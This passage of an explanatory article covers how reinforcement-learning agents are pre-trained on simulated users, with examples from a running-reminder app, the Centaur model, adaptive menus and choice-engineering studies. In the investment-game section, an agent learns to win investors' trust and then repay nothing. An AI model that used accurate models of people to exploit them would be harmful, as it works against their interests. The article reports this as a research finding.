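| A reminder brings running fully to mind, whatever the person is doing | Theory for the direction, a guess for the strength | When an app sends or withholds reminders at random, people run equally often either way |
| The effect is strongest at once and fades by a fifth each hour | Theory for the fading, a chosen value for the rate | After random reminders, more of the extra runs start in the second hour than in the first |
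| The urge to run is back to full 20 steps after a run | Theory for the recovery, a chosen value for the rate | Recorded gaps between runs show that people stay less likely to run for several days |
| People prefer certain weather, hours and weekdays as strongly as the records suggest | Data | Runs kept out of the fitting start in different conditions |
| In each type of weather, one hour of the day is the most popular | A modelling choice | Start times have both a morning and an evening peak |
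| A reminder adds most at the times when people already run most | A by-product of the formula | Random reminders add as many runs at unpopular times as at popular ones |
| Reminders never annoy people or wear off with repetition | An omission | People who get more reminders switch them off or respond less to each |
| One set of rates and preferences fits everyone | A simplification | The same people differ from the average week after week |
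| People who need reminders resemble people who record their runs | A guess | Inactive people choose other times, or do not start at all |

### Which assumptions shape the policy

Because the running records contain no reminders, they can't show whether the retention rate should be 0.8 or 0.2, or whether a reminder has any effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues chose 0.8 and 0.05 after checking the simulator's behaviour. The recovery rate is easier to test. The records give the date of each person's runs, so a developer could compare the real gaps between runs with the simulated ones.

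An app can collect the missing evidence by deciding at random, each time, whether to send a reminder. *How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* reports such a trial in Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. Notifications made people more likely to use the app soon afterwards. That supports assuming some jump after a reminder, though opening an app takes much less effort than going for a run.

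The assumed strength of the jump lacks evidence, but it may not matter much to the policy. The cap limits the agent to 14 reminders, and nothing in the model makes it worthwhile to send fewer, so the agent mainly learns when to send them. If every reminder were half as effective, the best times would be roughly the same. The agent would get less reward than the simulator predicted, but only slightly less than the best possible policy would get.

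The assumption that reminders add most at popular times will lead the agent to send them when people tend to run anyway. Suppose that urge and memory give a 1% chance of a run without a reminder and 4% with one. In conditions with a ratio of 1.4, the reminder raises the chance from 1.4% to 5.6%, which adds 4.2 points. In the rain, with a ratio of 0.5, it adds only 1.5 points. Real reminders might work better when people could run but rarely think of it.

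Wang, Scheider and colleagues (2021) analyse the same collection of runs in *What Are Good Situations for Running?* and raise a related problem. People may overlook good opportunities to run, and records of runs can't show those missed opportunities. The weather records show how common each kind of weather was, which partly makes up for the missing data on people who stayed at home, but they don't show who was free to run.

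Even the part of the model that rests on data could mislead the agent. For each combination of weather, wind and humidity, the simulator fits a bell curve to the starting hour and temperature. Wang, Scheider and colleagues found that less active runners often run between 9:00 and 12:00 and between 18:00 and 21:00. A bell curve fitted to two peaks has its own peak between them, so the simulator may favour the afternoon even if fewer people run then. A plot of starting times would show whether this happens.

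Pooling everyone's runs also gives frequent runners more influence. Wang, Scheider and colleagues divided runners into 4,257 people who averaged about 34 runs a year and 1,087 who averaged about 94. The frequent runners were a fifth of the people but accounted for about two fifths of the runs. Weather and surroundings had less effect on how far they ran, so a pooled model may understate how much bad weather discourages the people the app is meant to help.

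### A limit on reminders instead of annoyance

The cap of 14 reminders is the only protection against annoyance, and it limits the agent without changing how the simulated user responds. *The Design and Development of a Personalized Leisure Time Physical Activity Application* (Sporrel, De Boer and colleagues, 2021) bases the cap on a "user story", a short statement of what an imagined user wants, in this case no more than 14 messages a week, to avoid being disturbed too often. The number is a reasonable guess, but the cap allows the first 14 reminders as if they caused no annoyance and forbids the fifteenth, whereas real annoyance probably builds up gradually.

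The cap has a large effect in the simulator. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained one agent without the cap for 15,000 simulated weeks and then imposed it. The agent's reward dropped sharply, and they concluded that training should include the cap from the start.

A simulator can also include the burden of reminders. *From personalized timely notification to healthy habit formation* (Lisowska, Wilk and Peleg, 2021) simulates a cancer patient who receives prompts to walk and doesn't want more than three a day. Agents gained 20 points for any prompt that led to a walk and lost 10 for each prompt beyond the daily limit that didn't. All the reinforcement-learning agents learned to send fewer than three a day.

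Lisowska and colleagues also published something close to an assumption table. It lists the factors in their model and cites studies for many of them, but the citations mostly support the directions of the effects. Each factor scores 0 or 1 and counts equally with the others in its group, which they acknowledge is very simplified. They set the patient's threshold for walking so that hourly prompts would produce at least one walk in 70% of simulated programmes. A table that recorded only the citations would make the scoring and the threshold look better supported than they are.

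### What the agent learned in simulation

Wang, Zhang and colleagues used REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes decisions more likely when they led to a higher total reward than usual. In the training run they examined, after 100 simulated weeks the agent still sent all its reminders early in the week. By week 1,500 it was spreading them out. By week 16,000, after some 300 simulated years, it sent almost all of them in very good running conditions and seemed to hold back after the user had gone for a run.

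Each of these habits follows from an assumption in the table. Spreading the reminders out increases the agent's reward because memory fades, and waiting after a run does so because the urge takes time to recover. Only the preference for good running conditions is based on records of real people, and those people were not responding to reminders.

The trained agent earned more reward than three simpler schedules. One sent 14 reminders at random times in the week, another sent two at random times each day, and the third sent two a day at 12:00 and 16:00. All three ignored the weather and the user's recent runs. Since reminders are more effective under good conditions in this simulator, an agent that observes the conditions has an advantage. The comparison shows that the algorithm learned to use the conditions, but not that real people would run more. A simple rule based on the same records,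 such as sending reminders on dry Sunday mornings, would have been a stronger baseline.

### One week on real phones

*Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* (Wang, Sporrel and colleagues, 2021) reports a small trial of a policy pre-trained in simulation, run in the PAUL app (Playful data-driven Active Urban Living) from 18 November to 15 December 2019. Eleven people enrolled, and the paper analyses the seven who used the app for four weeks and received reminders. The app sent reminders only in the fourth week. One week was too short for the policy to adapt to anyone, so the reminders came from the pre-trained policy unchanged.

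The policy may have been trained on a different version of the simulator from the one published in 2021. Its listed inputs include the user's calendar but not the weather, and participants could walk as well as run. Its pre-training focused on people who struggled to keep running. The running records contain no calendars, so the policy could not have learned from them how people respond to a reminder during an appointment. The trial therefore provides some evidence about the assumptions that the two versions probably share, but little about values such as 0.8 and 0.05.

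The app sent 79 reminders, and participants clicked on 18 of them. They reacted to 15 within 50 minutes, or 19% of those sent. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 83.3% of reminders, which is the share of clicked reminders only. One participant clicked on most reminders but never exercised after them, while three others clicked on only a few and did exercise. The clicks suggest that some reminders brought exercise to mind, but they are weak evidence that reminders cause people to exercise.

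The study also recorded too little exercise to settle the matter. Participants went for six walks or runs in the week with reminders and 14 in the three weeks before, or 4.7 a week. If all 20 had fallen at random over the four weeks, the last week would have had six or more about 38% of the time. Four of the six came within five hours of a reminder. But participants received an average of 1.6 reminders a day, so the five-hour periods after them could cover up to eight of the app's twelve daytime hours. If they did, we would expect four of the six activities to fall in those periods by chance.

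Participants' answers are more informative about how a reminder's effect changes over time. Four of the seven wanted about an hour between the reminder and the exercise, two wanted less, and one wanted more than two hours. In the published simulator, the effect is strongest immediately, so the agent learns to send a reminder when conditions are right for running. The answers suggest sending it about an hour earlier. A developer could make the simulated effect peak after a delay and check whether the trained policy changes.

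Some participants said that wind, rain and short days had put them off. This fits the assumption that weather matters and suggests that the trial policy needed weather as an input. The published simulator includes the hour and the temperature but not daylight, so only the temperature distinguishes a dark December evening from a light June one.

Three participants felt that the reminders did not come at good times. One described thinking "Now I can't, now I can't" and said she could imagine removing the app. Most participants weren't annoyed, but one switched the reminders off for several days. The simulated user can't remove the app or switch off reminders, and one week is too short to tell how many real users eventually would. Participants also disagreed about how many reminders they wanted, which a model of one average user can't reflect.

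### The comparison with random timing

The 2021 paper does not include a comparison group, but a fuller report of the same study does. *Just-in-Time Prompts for Running, Walking, and Performing Strength Exercises* (Sporrel, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that 23 people were randomly assigned to either the pre-trained timing or random timing. Twenty finished, but only 13 wore their activity monitors long enough to be analysed. The change in their activity did not differ significantly between the groups. In interviews, people given the pre-trained timing were no more positive about it than people given random timing.

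The comparison was also uneven. A technical fault blocked the reminders in both groups, and the developers fixed it within a week for the group with random timing but only after three weeks for the group with the trained policy. The 2021 paper presents those three weeks as a planned baseline phase. The simulator predicted that the trained policy would beat random timing. The trial found no sign of this, but it was far too small to rule out a useful difference.

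A later trial by Google gives an idea of how many participants are needed. In *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) estimated that they would need 1,392 people per group to detect a difference of 200 steps a day. They enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users and analysed 7,711. Their agent learned from the participants' own responses, so the trial doesn't test pre-training on simulated users. According to the slides from May 2021, the coronavirus had delayed a planned pilot study of the running policy. No larger trial of that policy seems to have followed.

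Lee and colleagues provide evidence about the assumption that every reminder brings exercise fully to mind. One group received a daily message with random content, sent at random in the morning or afternoon. In the first month, its daily step count rose by 78 more than that of a group without these messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When the agent chose the message and the time, the increase was 218 steps greater than with random choices. In the second month, this advantage was 147 steps and no longer statistically significant.

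All groups still received Fitbit's ordinary activity reminders, and the results count steps rather than runs, so they don't refute the running model, but they suggest that a poorly chosen message may achieve very little. In the running simulator, every reminder raises memory to its maximum and none is penalised, so the agent gains no reward by sending fewer than 14 a week. If many real reminders have almost no effect, a policy that sends fewer could produce nearly as much exercise with less annoyance, but it would never score higher in this simulator.

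## Checking that the model predicts people under the agent's own actions

A list of assumptions shows a developer where a user model might be wrong, but checking whether it is wrong requires data on real people. The result depends heavily on what the developer compares. Much of the published evidence for user models comes from the least demanding comparison, predicting recorded choices one at a time. The table orders four tests by how closely they match the conditions the agent will create.

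| Test | What the developer compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Next choice | Predicted and real choices, one at a time, for people whose data played no part in the fitting | Wrong responses to the agent, and errors that build up over a sequence |
| Running alone | Whole sequences that the model generates and whole sequences from people | Wrong responses to actions that the old system never took |
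| Random actions | Predicted and real responses when chance picks the action | Wrong responses to patterns of actions that chance rarely produces |
| Trained policy | Predicted and real responses when the trained policy picks the action | Better policies that the agent did not find |

Only the trained-policy test puts people in the situations that the agent creates. The developer can run it only after training an agent, so the less demanding tests are worth running first to rule out bad user models.

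### A good predictor can ignore the agent

In the next-choice test, the model predicts each choice from the person's real history. If it gets Tuesday's choice wrong, it still receives the real one before it predicts Wednesday's. Cognitive modellers call this *tracing*, and it resembles *teacher forcing* in machine learning (Chen, Chirra and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Neural Network based Cognitive Models of Dynamic Decision-Making by Humans*). The test favours models that rely on repetition, because people tend to do what they did last time.

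*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game of two options. One option pays out more often until the odds swap without warning. People notice after several trials and switch to the other one. A model that repeats the person's previous choice with a fixed probability predicts most choices well and fails only around the switch. When the same model runs alone, it uses its own previous choice instead of the person's, and nothing in it responds to the new odds.

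An agent that controlled the payouts could learn nothing useful from this model. The simulated user would behave the same way whatever the agent paid out, so every policy would earn the same reward on average.

A less extreme case shows how a developer could pick the wrong model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an app's users run on 80% of evenings and the other half on 10%. The app sends reminders on a random half of evenings, and a run is 5 percentage points more likely with a reminder than without. Model A includes each user's habit but not the effect of reminders. Model B includes the exact effect of a reminder but treats all users alike. Researchers usually score such models by *log-likelihood*, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Converted back into a probability, the score is 66% for model A and 50.3% for model B, while a coin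 toss would score 50%. A developer who chose by this score would pick model A, and an agent trained on it would learn that reminders have no effect.

Holding back situations as well as people makes the test harder. Chen and colleagues modelled people deciding whether emails were genuine or phishing. In one version of their test, they fitted the models to each person's decisions on the first 50 emails and predicted their decisions on the last 10, which the original experimenters had deliberately drawn from a different mix. This shows whether a model still predicts well after some change, though not necessarily the change an agent would cause.

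### Centaur: strong predictions, disputed simulations

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, an attempt at a user model for almost any task. The researchers further trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. They wrote the experiments as text, so Centaur can take part in any experiment that someone can describe in words. If it also behaved like a person in new experiments, developers would no longer need to write a model for each task.

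On participants held back from training, Centaur's score corresponds to a probability of about 64% for the choice the person made. Cognitive models designed for each task scored about 57%, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment. Namazova and colleagues point out that this procedure puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each person separately.

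Some of Centaur's accuracy doesn't depend on what the person was shown in the experiment. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, removed information from Centaur's input on the four tasks where it had captured people's behavior best. Without the instructions, Centaur still predicted better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. Given only the person's past choices, it still beat them on two. That last input contains no outcomes, offers or messages, so it contains nothing that an agent could change.

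Centaur's predictions did get significantly worse when the information was removed, so the model was using some of it. But the overall score doesn't separate people's habits from their responses to events, and an agent can influence only the responses. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur mostly didn't follow the order, and it still predicted the original participants better than the cognitive models did. A simulated user with this tendency might respond too little when an agent changes what it tells people.

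The main dispute is about what Centaur does when it runs alone. Binz and colleagues ran it this way and considered this a much stronger test than prediction. One of their tasks was the *horizon task*, in which a player chooses between two options with uncertain payouts and has either one free choice or six. Binz and colleagues counted the average scores, 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people, as equivalent. Centaur also sought out the less familiar option about as much as people did. In another task, it reproduced the mixture of learning styles found among people instead of a single average style.

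Namazova and colleagues also ran the horizon task but reached a different conclusion. People explore more when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur did not show this effect, and its choices did not improve over the game as people's did. Both findings could be right, since a simulated player can match a person's total score while exploring at the wrong times. The timing of exploration matters more than the total score for an agent that decides when to intervene.

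In the game where the odds swap, Centaur never switched sides in some runs. Plain Llama predicted the choices less accurately but switched more realistically when it ran alone. The data in this task came from a simple learning model, not from people, so the result doesn't show that a better predictor of people can be a worse simulator of them.

Their third task does use human data. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards and notice when it changes. Centaur, which was not trained on this task, made many more errors than people, both by continuing to use an old rule and by abandoning the right one. A model built for the task did better than Centaur at both prediction and simulation.

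Other critics report similar problems outside the familiar experiments. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* describes tests in which Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that simple experimental manipulations make its behavior wildly implausible. Memory errors would matter in the running simulator, where the value of a reminder depends on how quickly the user forgets it.

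When the paper came out, Binz conceded to The New York Times (2025) that Centaur did not yet point to a new theory of the mind. That matters less to a developer, who can train an agent on a model that explains nothing as long as it behaves like a person. The best evidence that Centaur does is still the simulations in the original paper. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) also describes the data that models like Centaur generate as often hard to tell from human data, but it calls for continual calibration against data from people outside the model's training data.

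A model that predicts people better can also be better at simulating them. In *Predictive and Interpretable*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2023) fitted several models to 825 people who chose repeatedly among four options with drifting payouts. The simplest model, the learning rule V + α(r − V) described earlier, learned to play the game, but when it ran alone it did not reproduce patterns typical of people, such as how many times in a row they pick the same option. A flexible neural network predicted the choices of new people better and reproduced all the patterns the researchers checked. But the simulated players faced the same game as the people in the data, so the result doesn't show how the network would respond to an agent that controlled the payouts.

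### A model fitted to one set of data

A change of participants or rules can make a model's predictions inaccurate even before an agent is involved. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared models of how people choose between gambles across several datasets, including a large one from an online experiment. When one gamble was plainly better than the other, the online participants' choices were closer to an even split than the theory would suggest, as if they were choosing more carelessly.

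A neural network fitted to choices from a laboratory study predicted the online choices much better once Thomas and colleagues added a model of this extra randomness. Their result suggests that a network fitted to one group can carry that group's level of attention into its predictions about other people. If a developer fits a user model to paid online participants and releases the agent to patients who care about the outcome, the simulated users may be more erratic than the patients.

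Changing the rules slightly can harm predictions just as much. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a game that adds a third option to the horizon task. Centaur gave a typical probability of about 66% to the choice that people made. A cognitive model designed for this kind of task gave about 38%, compared with 33% for guessing. Centaur handled the extra option well, although this was again a next-choice test. Developers who take a well-tested model from a psychology journal and alter the task to fit their product could run into the same problem as the cognitive model.

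### Steering people with a model of them

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) provides the clearest measurement of how well a policy carries over from a user model to people. In the paper's main task, a participant chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, the participant sees a smiley face for winning a cent or a sad face for winning nothing. Before each choice, the agent decides which squares would win. It earns a reward whenever the participant picks the target square, such as the left one. The agent must assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so it can't make the target win every time.

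The user model was a small recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted it to 484 people who had played the game without the agent. They then trained the agent on the network, compared 162 versions by their average success in simulation, and kept the best.

The agent learned to place wins on the target square when the participant was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the participant was likely to miss them. It often began with a run of wins on the target. Once the simulated participant was choosing the target consistently, the agent used up the other square's wins without the participant seeing them, and placed wins on the target only occasionally. If the participant switched to the other square, the agent briefly placed wins on the target more often.

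Simulated participants chose the target on 76.4% of trials. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the agent on 157 new people, the participants chose the target on 70% of trials, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of wins. The sim-to-real gap was therefore 6.4 percentage points, and the agent achieved about three quarters of the predicted increase over 50%. The cause of the shortfall is unknown.

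Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the gap may reflect differences between the people who supplied the data and the people they tested. They also discuss extrapolation error, which they had tried to limit by using a small network with ten internal units. Selecting the best of 162 versions in simulation may also have favoured one that scored well because of the network's mistakes. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

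The design also helped the policy carry over to real participants. During the experiment, the user model kept updating its summary with each participant's real choices, and the agent used that summary to choose its next action. A wrong prediction on one trial therefore did not become part of the history for the next, as it would in pure simulation, where errors can compound. A reminder app can do the same if it records how users respond. If it can't observe whether they went for a run, its summary will drift from their actual behavior.

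### What the wrong user model would have cost

Dezfouli and colleagues also report what happens when an agent trained on one user model plays against another. They trained a second agent in the same way but on a network fitted to simulated players who used *Q-learning*, a textbook reinforcement-learning method that in this game amounts to a version of the learning rule V + α(r − V). The table shows how often each agent got its opponent to choose the target.

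| Agent trained on | Tested on | Target chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Network fitted to Q-learning | The same network | 73.8% |
| Network fitted to Q-learning | Network fitted to people | 58.1% |
| Network fitted to people | The same network | 76.4% |
| Network fitted to people | Network fitted to Q-learning | 55.2% |
| Network fitted to people | 157 real people | 70% |

Q-learning is a respectable model of human learning, and a developer who had only that model would have expected an agent trained on it to reach 73.8%. Against the network fitted to people, that agent reached 58.1%, only slightly better than an even split and 18.3 points below the agent trained on the network itself.

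However, the opponent in that comparison was a model. No real person played against the agent trained on Q-learning, so 58.1% is only a prediction. The same network overestimated the other agent's success with people by 6.4 points, but it would be wrong to subtract 6.4 from 58.1, because only the other agent had trained against this network and had a chance to exploit its errors.

### When the data come from random actions

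In a third experiment, Dezfouli and colleagues collected the kind of data a random-action test needs. Participants played a ten-round investment game. In each round, they received 20 units of money and could send some to a trustee. The experimenters tripled the amount sent, and the trustee returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount. For 232 participants, the trustee chose the percentage at random, so the data show how people responded to high and low repayments that followed no strategy.

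With data like these, the developer should check how people's responses differ with the agent's action, as well as the average response. If people invest 12 units after a generous repayment and 6 after a small one, a model that always predicts 9 has the right average when both repayments are equally common. But an agent trained on that model would gain nothing by repaying generously. In the real data, people generally invested more after a larger repayment, and a useful user model has to reproduce that increase.

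Random data still cover only a tiny part of what the agent can do. Ten rounds with five possible repayments allow nearly ten million sequences, and 232 participants can experience at most 232 of them. One agent trained to maximise its own earnings learned to make high repayments at first, which won the investors' trust, then cut them sharply and return nothing in the last round. Few random sequences follow this pattern, so the user model had to extrapolate from people's responses to individual repayments.

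The extrapolation worked reasonably well. Dezfouli and colleagues tested this agent on 209 new people, and it earned significantly more than a trustee who repaid at random. They trained another agent to equalise the two players' total earnings, and with 155 new people it left a smaller difference than random repayments did. Both agents did slightly worse with people than in simulation. The results also show that a valid user model doesn't make a policy benign, since a more accurate model lets an agent learn to exploit people more effectively if its reward favours that.

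Their remaining experiment had a smaller effect. Participants had to press a key for common shapes and hold back for rare ones, and the agent chose when the rare shapes appeared. The agent had trained on a model of 770 people who saw the rare shapes at random times. People made 11.7 errors in 350 trials with the agent's timing and 9.5 with random timing. Unlike the agent in the two-square game, this agent received no information about the participant's responses, so it could not adjust its choices to them.

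### The choice-engineering competition

The two-square game comes from Dan and Loewenstein's *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019), which launched a competition to test whether computational models steer people better than psychological intuition does. Entrants had to spread 25 wins for each square over 100 trials so that people would favour one square. Even for schedules fixed in advance, there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities, far too many to try on people, but an entrant can use a computational model to search for a good one.

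Dan and Loewenstein first showed in simulation that a schedule optimised for the wrong user model can do worse than one based on intuition. Their simulated participants, who used Q-learning, chose the target on 64% of trials under a schedule optimised for Q-learning, 55% under a simple schedule based on intuition, and 53% under a schedule optimised for a different model, CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration).

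CATIE's result reversed when the schedules were tested on real people. Technion UK (2025), reporting the results published by Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, said the schedule based on CATIE was the most effective. CATIE combines several habits, such as repeating the last choice and following recent trends, and may describe people better than Q-learning does. The 2019 simulation could not have shown this because its simulated participants were Q-learners.

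A competitor's account, *Behind RaCaS*, qualifies the victory for computational models, reporting that the best of all the entries, at 69.8%, was an adaptive algorithm based on intuition. The competition tested all the entries on 3,521 people and had a separate track for algorithms that adapted to each participant's choices. The winning algorithm, RaCaS (Regularity as Carrot and Stick), was built on the idea that people are drawn to patterns they can predict. It gave wins on the target square in a regular sequence, with intervals that grew as the participant stayed with that square, and made the sequence less predictable if the participant left. Technion UK's ranking presumably refers to the schedules fixed in advance. The RaCaS team's best fixed schedule, also based on intuition, reached about 64% and was not significantly different from the winner of that track.

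The agent that Dezfouli and colleagues trained on a fitted user model reached 70% with people in the same kind of game, about the same as a carefully designed algorithm based on a psychological insight. It did better than the hand-made fixed schedule, though these were separate experiments with different participants. The agent trained on Q-learning was predicted to reach only 58.1%, which is below the fixed schedule. A developer with a poor user model and a good hand-made rule might therefore do better to release the rule.

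The competition scored the schedules, not the models' predictions, so CATIE's success doesn't show that it would predict people's next choices better than the other models. A model can predict habits poorly and still identify which payouts change people's minds. A good model can also produce a poor schedule if the entrant searches badly. For pre-training, a model's record of producing effective actions is more relevant than its record of predicting choices, but that record covers only the kind of action people experienced.

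### Adaptive menus

Policies trained with cognitive models have also worked in settings closer to an ordinary product. In *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Todi, Bailly and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to rearrange items in a computer menu. Moving a frequently used item to the top can save time, but a user who remembers its old position may lose time looking for it. The agent used models of how people search menus to estimate both effects, and it planned several changes ahead.

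With real users, this policy did better than both leaving the menu alone and sorting the items by how often people used them. Sorting by frequency is a sensible rule that needs no simulator, so it is a much tougher comparison than the random schedules in the running study. The task also suited the method, because researchers have studied visual search in menus for decades and each selection gives a quick, measurable result. Just as important, the user model included the main harm the agent could do, disrupting what people had already learned, so the agent had a reason to leave the menu unchanged when a new arrangement would not be worth the effort of learning it.

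## People who differ from the average user

The agent that steered people in the two-square game got them to choose the target on 70% of trials, on average. The average would be the same if half the players had chosen the target 90% of the time and the other half 50%, in which case the agent would have had no effect on the second half. Similarly, a user model can match the average of many people without matching any one of them, and an agent trained on it may not suit any of them.

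### Three policies for one reminder app

Suppose that half of an app's users want 3 reminders a week, the other half want 14, and a schedule helps a user only if it is within two reminders a week of the number they want. The average of the numbers users want is 8.5. The best schedule depends on the developer's goal.

| Aim | What the agent sends | Users it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Do best for a simulated average person | 8 or 9 reminders to everyone | None |
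| Do best on average with a single schedule | 3 to everyone, or 14 to everyone | Half |
| Do best for each person | 3 or 14, depending on the user | All, once the agent knows who wants which |

Here, a schedule designed for the average person helps nobody, while the schedule with the best average result helps half the users.

What the agent learns depends on how its simulated users vary and on what it can observe. If every simulated user is a copy of the average one, the agent learns to send eight or nine reminders, which helps all the simulated users but no real ones. If the simulated users vary but the agent can't tell them apart, it learns the best single schedule. If they vary and the agent also keeps a record of how each user has responded, it can learn to try one schedule and change it when it doesn't work. Training on identical users doesn't reward this strategy, because their responses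 carry no information about what kind of user the agent faces.

Suppose the agent starts everyone on 3 reminders and switches to 14 after one week without success. Half the users get the right schedule in the first week and all of them do afterwards, so over ten weeks the schedule is right 95% of the time. Starting with 14 would give the same figure, but people who want 3 may delete the app before the agent switches. The agent can learn to start with 3 only if simulated users can also delete the app.

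In this example, a cold-start agent that picked a number from 1 to 14 at random would help 29% of users in the first week, and the pre-trained agent would help none. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' argument that an agent able to deal with an average user is already much better than one that starts cold.

The example is extreme. If everyone wanted between 7 and 10 reminders, 8 or 9 would help them all. Averaging also does less damage when a slightly wrong schedule still helps a little. The participants in the PAUL trial wanted different numbers of reminders, but seven people can't show how widely a whole population differs.

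### Average curves that describe nobody

Averaging can also give the developer a false theory of how people behave. Suppose ten students are learning a rule and each grasps it suddenly, one in the first lesson, another in the second, and so on. The class average rises by ten percentage points per lesson, so it looks as if every student learns gradually.

A tutoring agent trained on a model of that average would learn to ignore useful evidence. After five lessons, every simulated student answers half the questions correctly, so three correct answers in a row are just luck. A real student at that point either knows the rule or doesn't. If the answers are hard to guess, three correct ones in a row show that she can move on, but the agent would keep giving her lessons she no longer needs.

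The psychologist William Estes warned in 1956 that endlessly many kinds of individual curve can produce the same average curve. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts this warning and applies it to people who discover a rule suddenly but at different times. *Slow or sudden*, a 2022 review, traces the concern back to the 1930s and argues that averages hide how quickly many animals go from novice to expert.

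Musfeld and Oberauer (2026), in *Revisiting Hebb*, simulated one group of learners who improved gradually at different rates and another who each learned in a single step at different times. The two groups' average learning curves were almost identical. Musfeld and Oberauer then analysed two memory experiments with about 300 people each, in which one list of letters or one pattern of coloured squares recurred among new ones. Average performance on the repeated material rose gradually, but the people who learned it typically showed no improvement for a while and then improved steeply. Others never learned it.

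Sudden changes also occur in other kinds of practice. *Power Steps to Perfection* describes people practising four tasks. The group curves were smooth, but a smooth curve best described only 14% to 22% of individuals. Individuals don't always learn in one step, though. Harris fitted curves to individual rats and found that they often started responding late but then improved fairly gradually.

A developer should plot individual learning curves before choosing a user model. Individual records are noisy, however, and a chance run of correct answers can look like a sudden discovery. In *Risks of drawing inferences about cognitive processes from model fits*, Estes and Maddox (2005) compare the risks of fitting models to individuals with those of fitting them to averages.

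As a compromise, Musfeld and Oberauer's statistical model uses data from the whole group to estimate when each person starts to learn and how fast, and it allows for people who never learn. A simulator could draw a starting point and a speed for each student and make some students unable to learn from repetition alone. The agent could then learn to stop practice when a student has mastered the material and to try something else when practice isn't working.

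### Fitting the model to each user

Fitting the user model's parameters to each real user works only if a parameter measured in one situation also applies in another and stays roughly the same until the agent uses it.

Learning rates, at least, carry over poorly from one task to another. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. The average learning rate after a good outcome was 0.07 in one task, 0.22 in another and 0.77 in the third. If each outcome updates an estimate V to V + α(r − V), and a win counts as r = 1, five wins in a row raise the estimate from 0 to 0.30 at the lowest rate and to more than 0.99 at the highest. The rate was highest in the task where the better option switched without warning, so people seem to have adapted their learning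 rate to the task.

The parameter values differed more between tasks than between people. People who learned quickly from good outcomes in one task were slightly more likely to do so in a similar task, but this link disappeared for the two least similar tasks. The randomness of people's choices partly carried over between tasks. To check their method, Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who kept the same parameters in all three tasks, and the analysis correctly showed that the parameters carried over. The weak agreement between tasks in real people was therefore not just a failure of measurement.

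Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, gave 548 people five tasks and retested 115 of them two weeks later. As in earlier work, parameters that should have measured similar things in different tasks were mostly unrelated. The results for stability within each task were more encouraging. Fitting the two sessions separately gave an average reliability of 0.43, on a scale where 1 means that people's relative positions stayed the same. Fitting them together, which allows for measurement noise, raised it to 0.64.

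A reliability of 0.43 is of little use to a developer who has measured each user once. If a user's value is one standard deviation above the average, the best prediction for the next session is only 0.43 standard deviations above it. The typical error of such predictions is just 10% smaller than if the developer had assumed that everyone was average. With a reliability of 0.64, the error would be 23% smaller. But 0.64 describes how stable people are without the noise, and a value from a single session still contains it.

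Reliability also depends on the task and on practice. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (2025) found reliabilities between 0.11 and 0.51 over six weeks for different measures of exploration. In *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* (2025), people's estimated sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled from day 1 to day 3, then levelled off. A simulated user based on the first session would have greatly underestimated that sensitivity by day 3.

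Some of the variation may reflect real changes in the person. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* (2023) found that learning parameters were about as stable as momentary states. A developer who fits these parameters to users should therefore measure the parameters in the app itself, update them often, and give the simulator a range of plausible values for each person.

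### Training on a population of simulated users

If the agent trains on simulated users that cover the whole plausible range, the developer doesn't need exact parameter values for any of them. The agent learns to infer from users' responses what kind of user each one is. After release, it treats a real person like the simulated users who responded in the same way.

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Sim2Rec*, tested this approach with drivers at the ride-hailing company DidiChuxing. They trained two policies on the same set of simulators. One learned to infer which simulated user it was dealing with, and the other treated all users alike. In a seven-day live test, the adaptive policy improved results by 6.9% and the uniform policy by 0.1%, which suggests that almost all the benefit came from adapting to the drivers. But a week is a short test for a method meant to improve long-term engagement.

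The method depends on the simulated population including users like the real one. Suppose the simulated users of the reminder app want between 1 and 10 reminders a week. The agent will treat a real user who wants 14 as someone who wants 10, so it will send her 10 and fail to help her. A wider population would include her, but the agent would then have more possibilities to rule out by trying schedules on real people.

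Training on varied simulators also can't correct a mistake they all share. In Chen and colleagues' simulators, 15% of drivers always fell into a group whose responses were implausible, so an agent can't learn how those drivers really respond by training on more simulators with the same error. Asking a language model to play a thousand characters may not help much either, because language models tend to miss much of the variety among people.

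### Borrowing data from similar users

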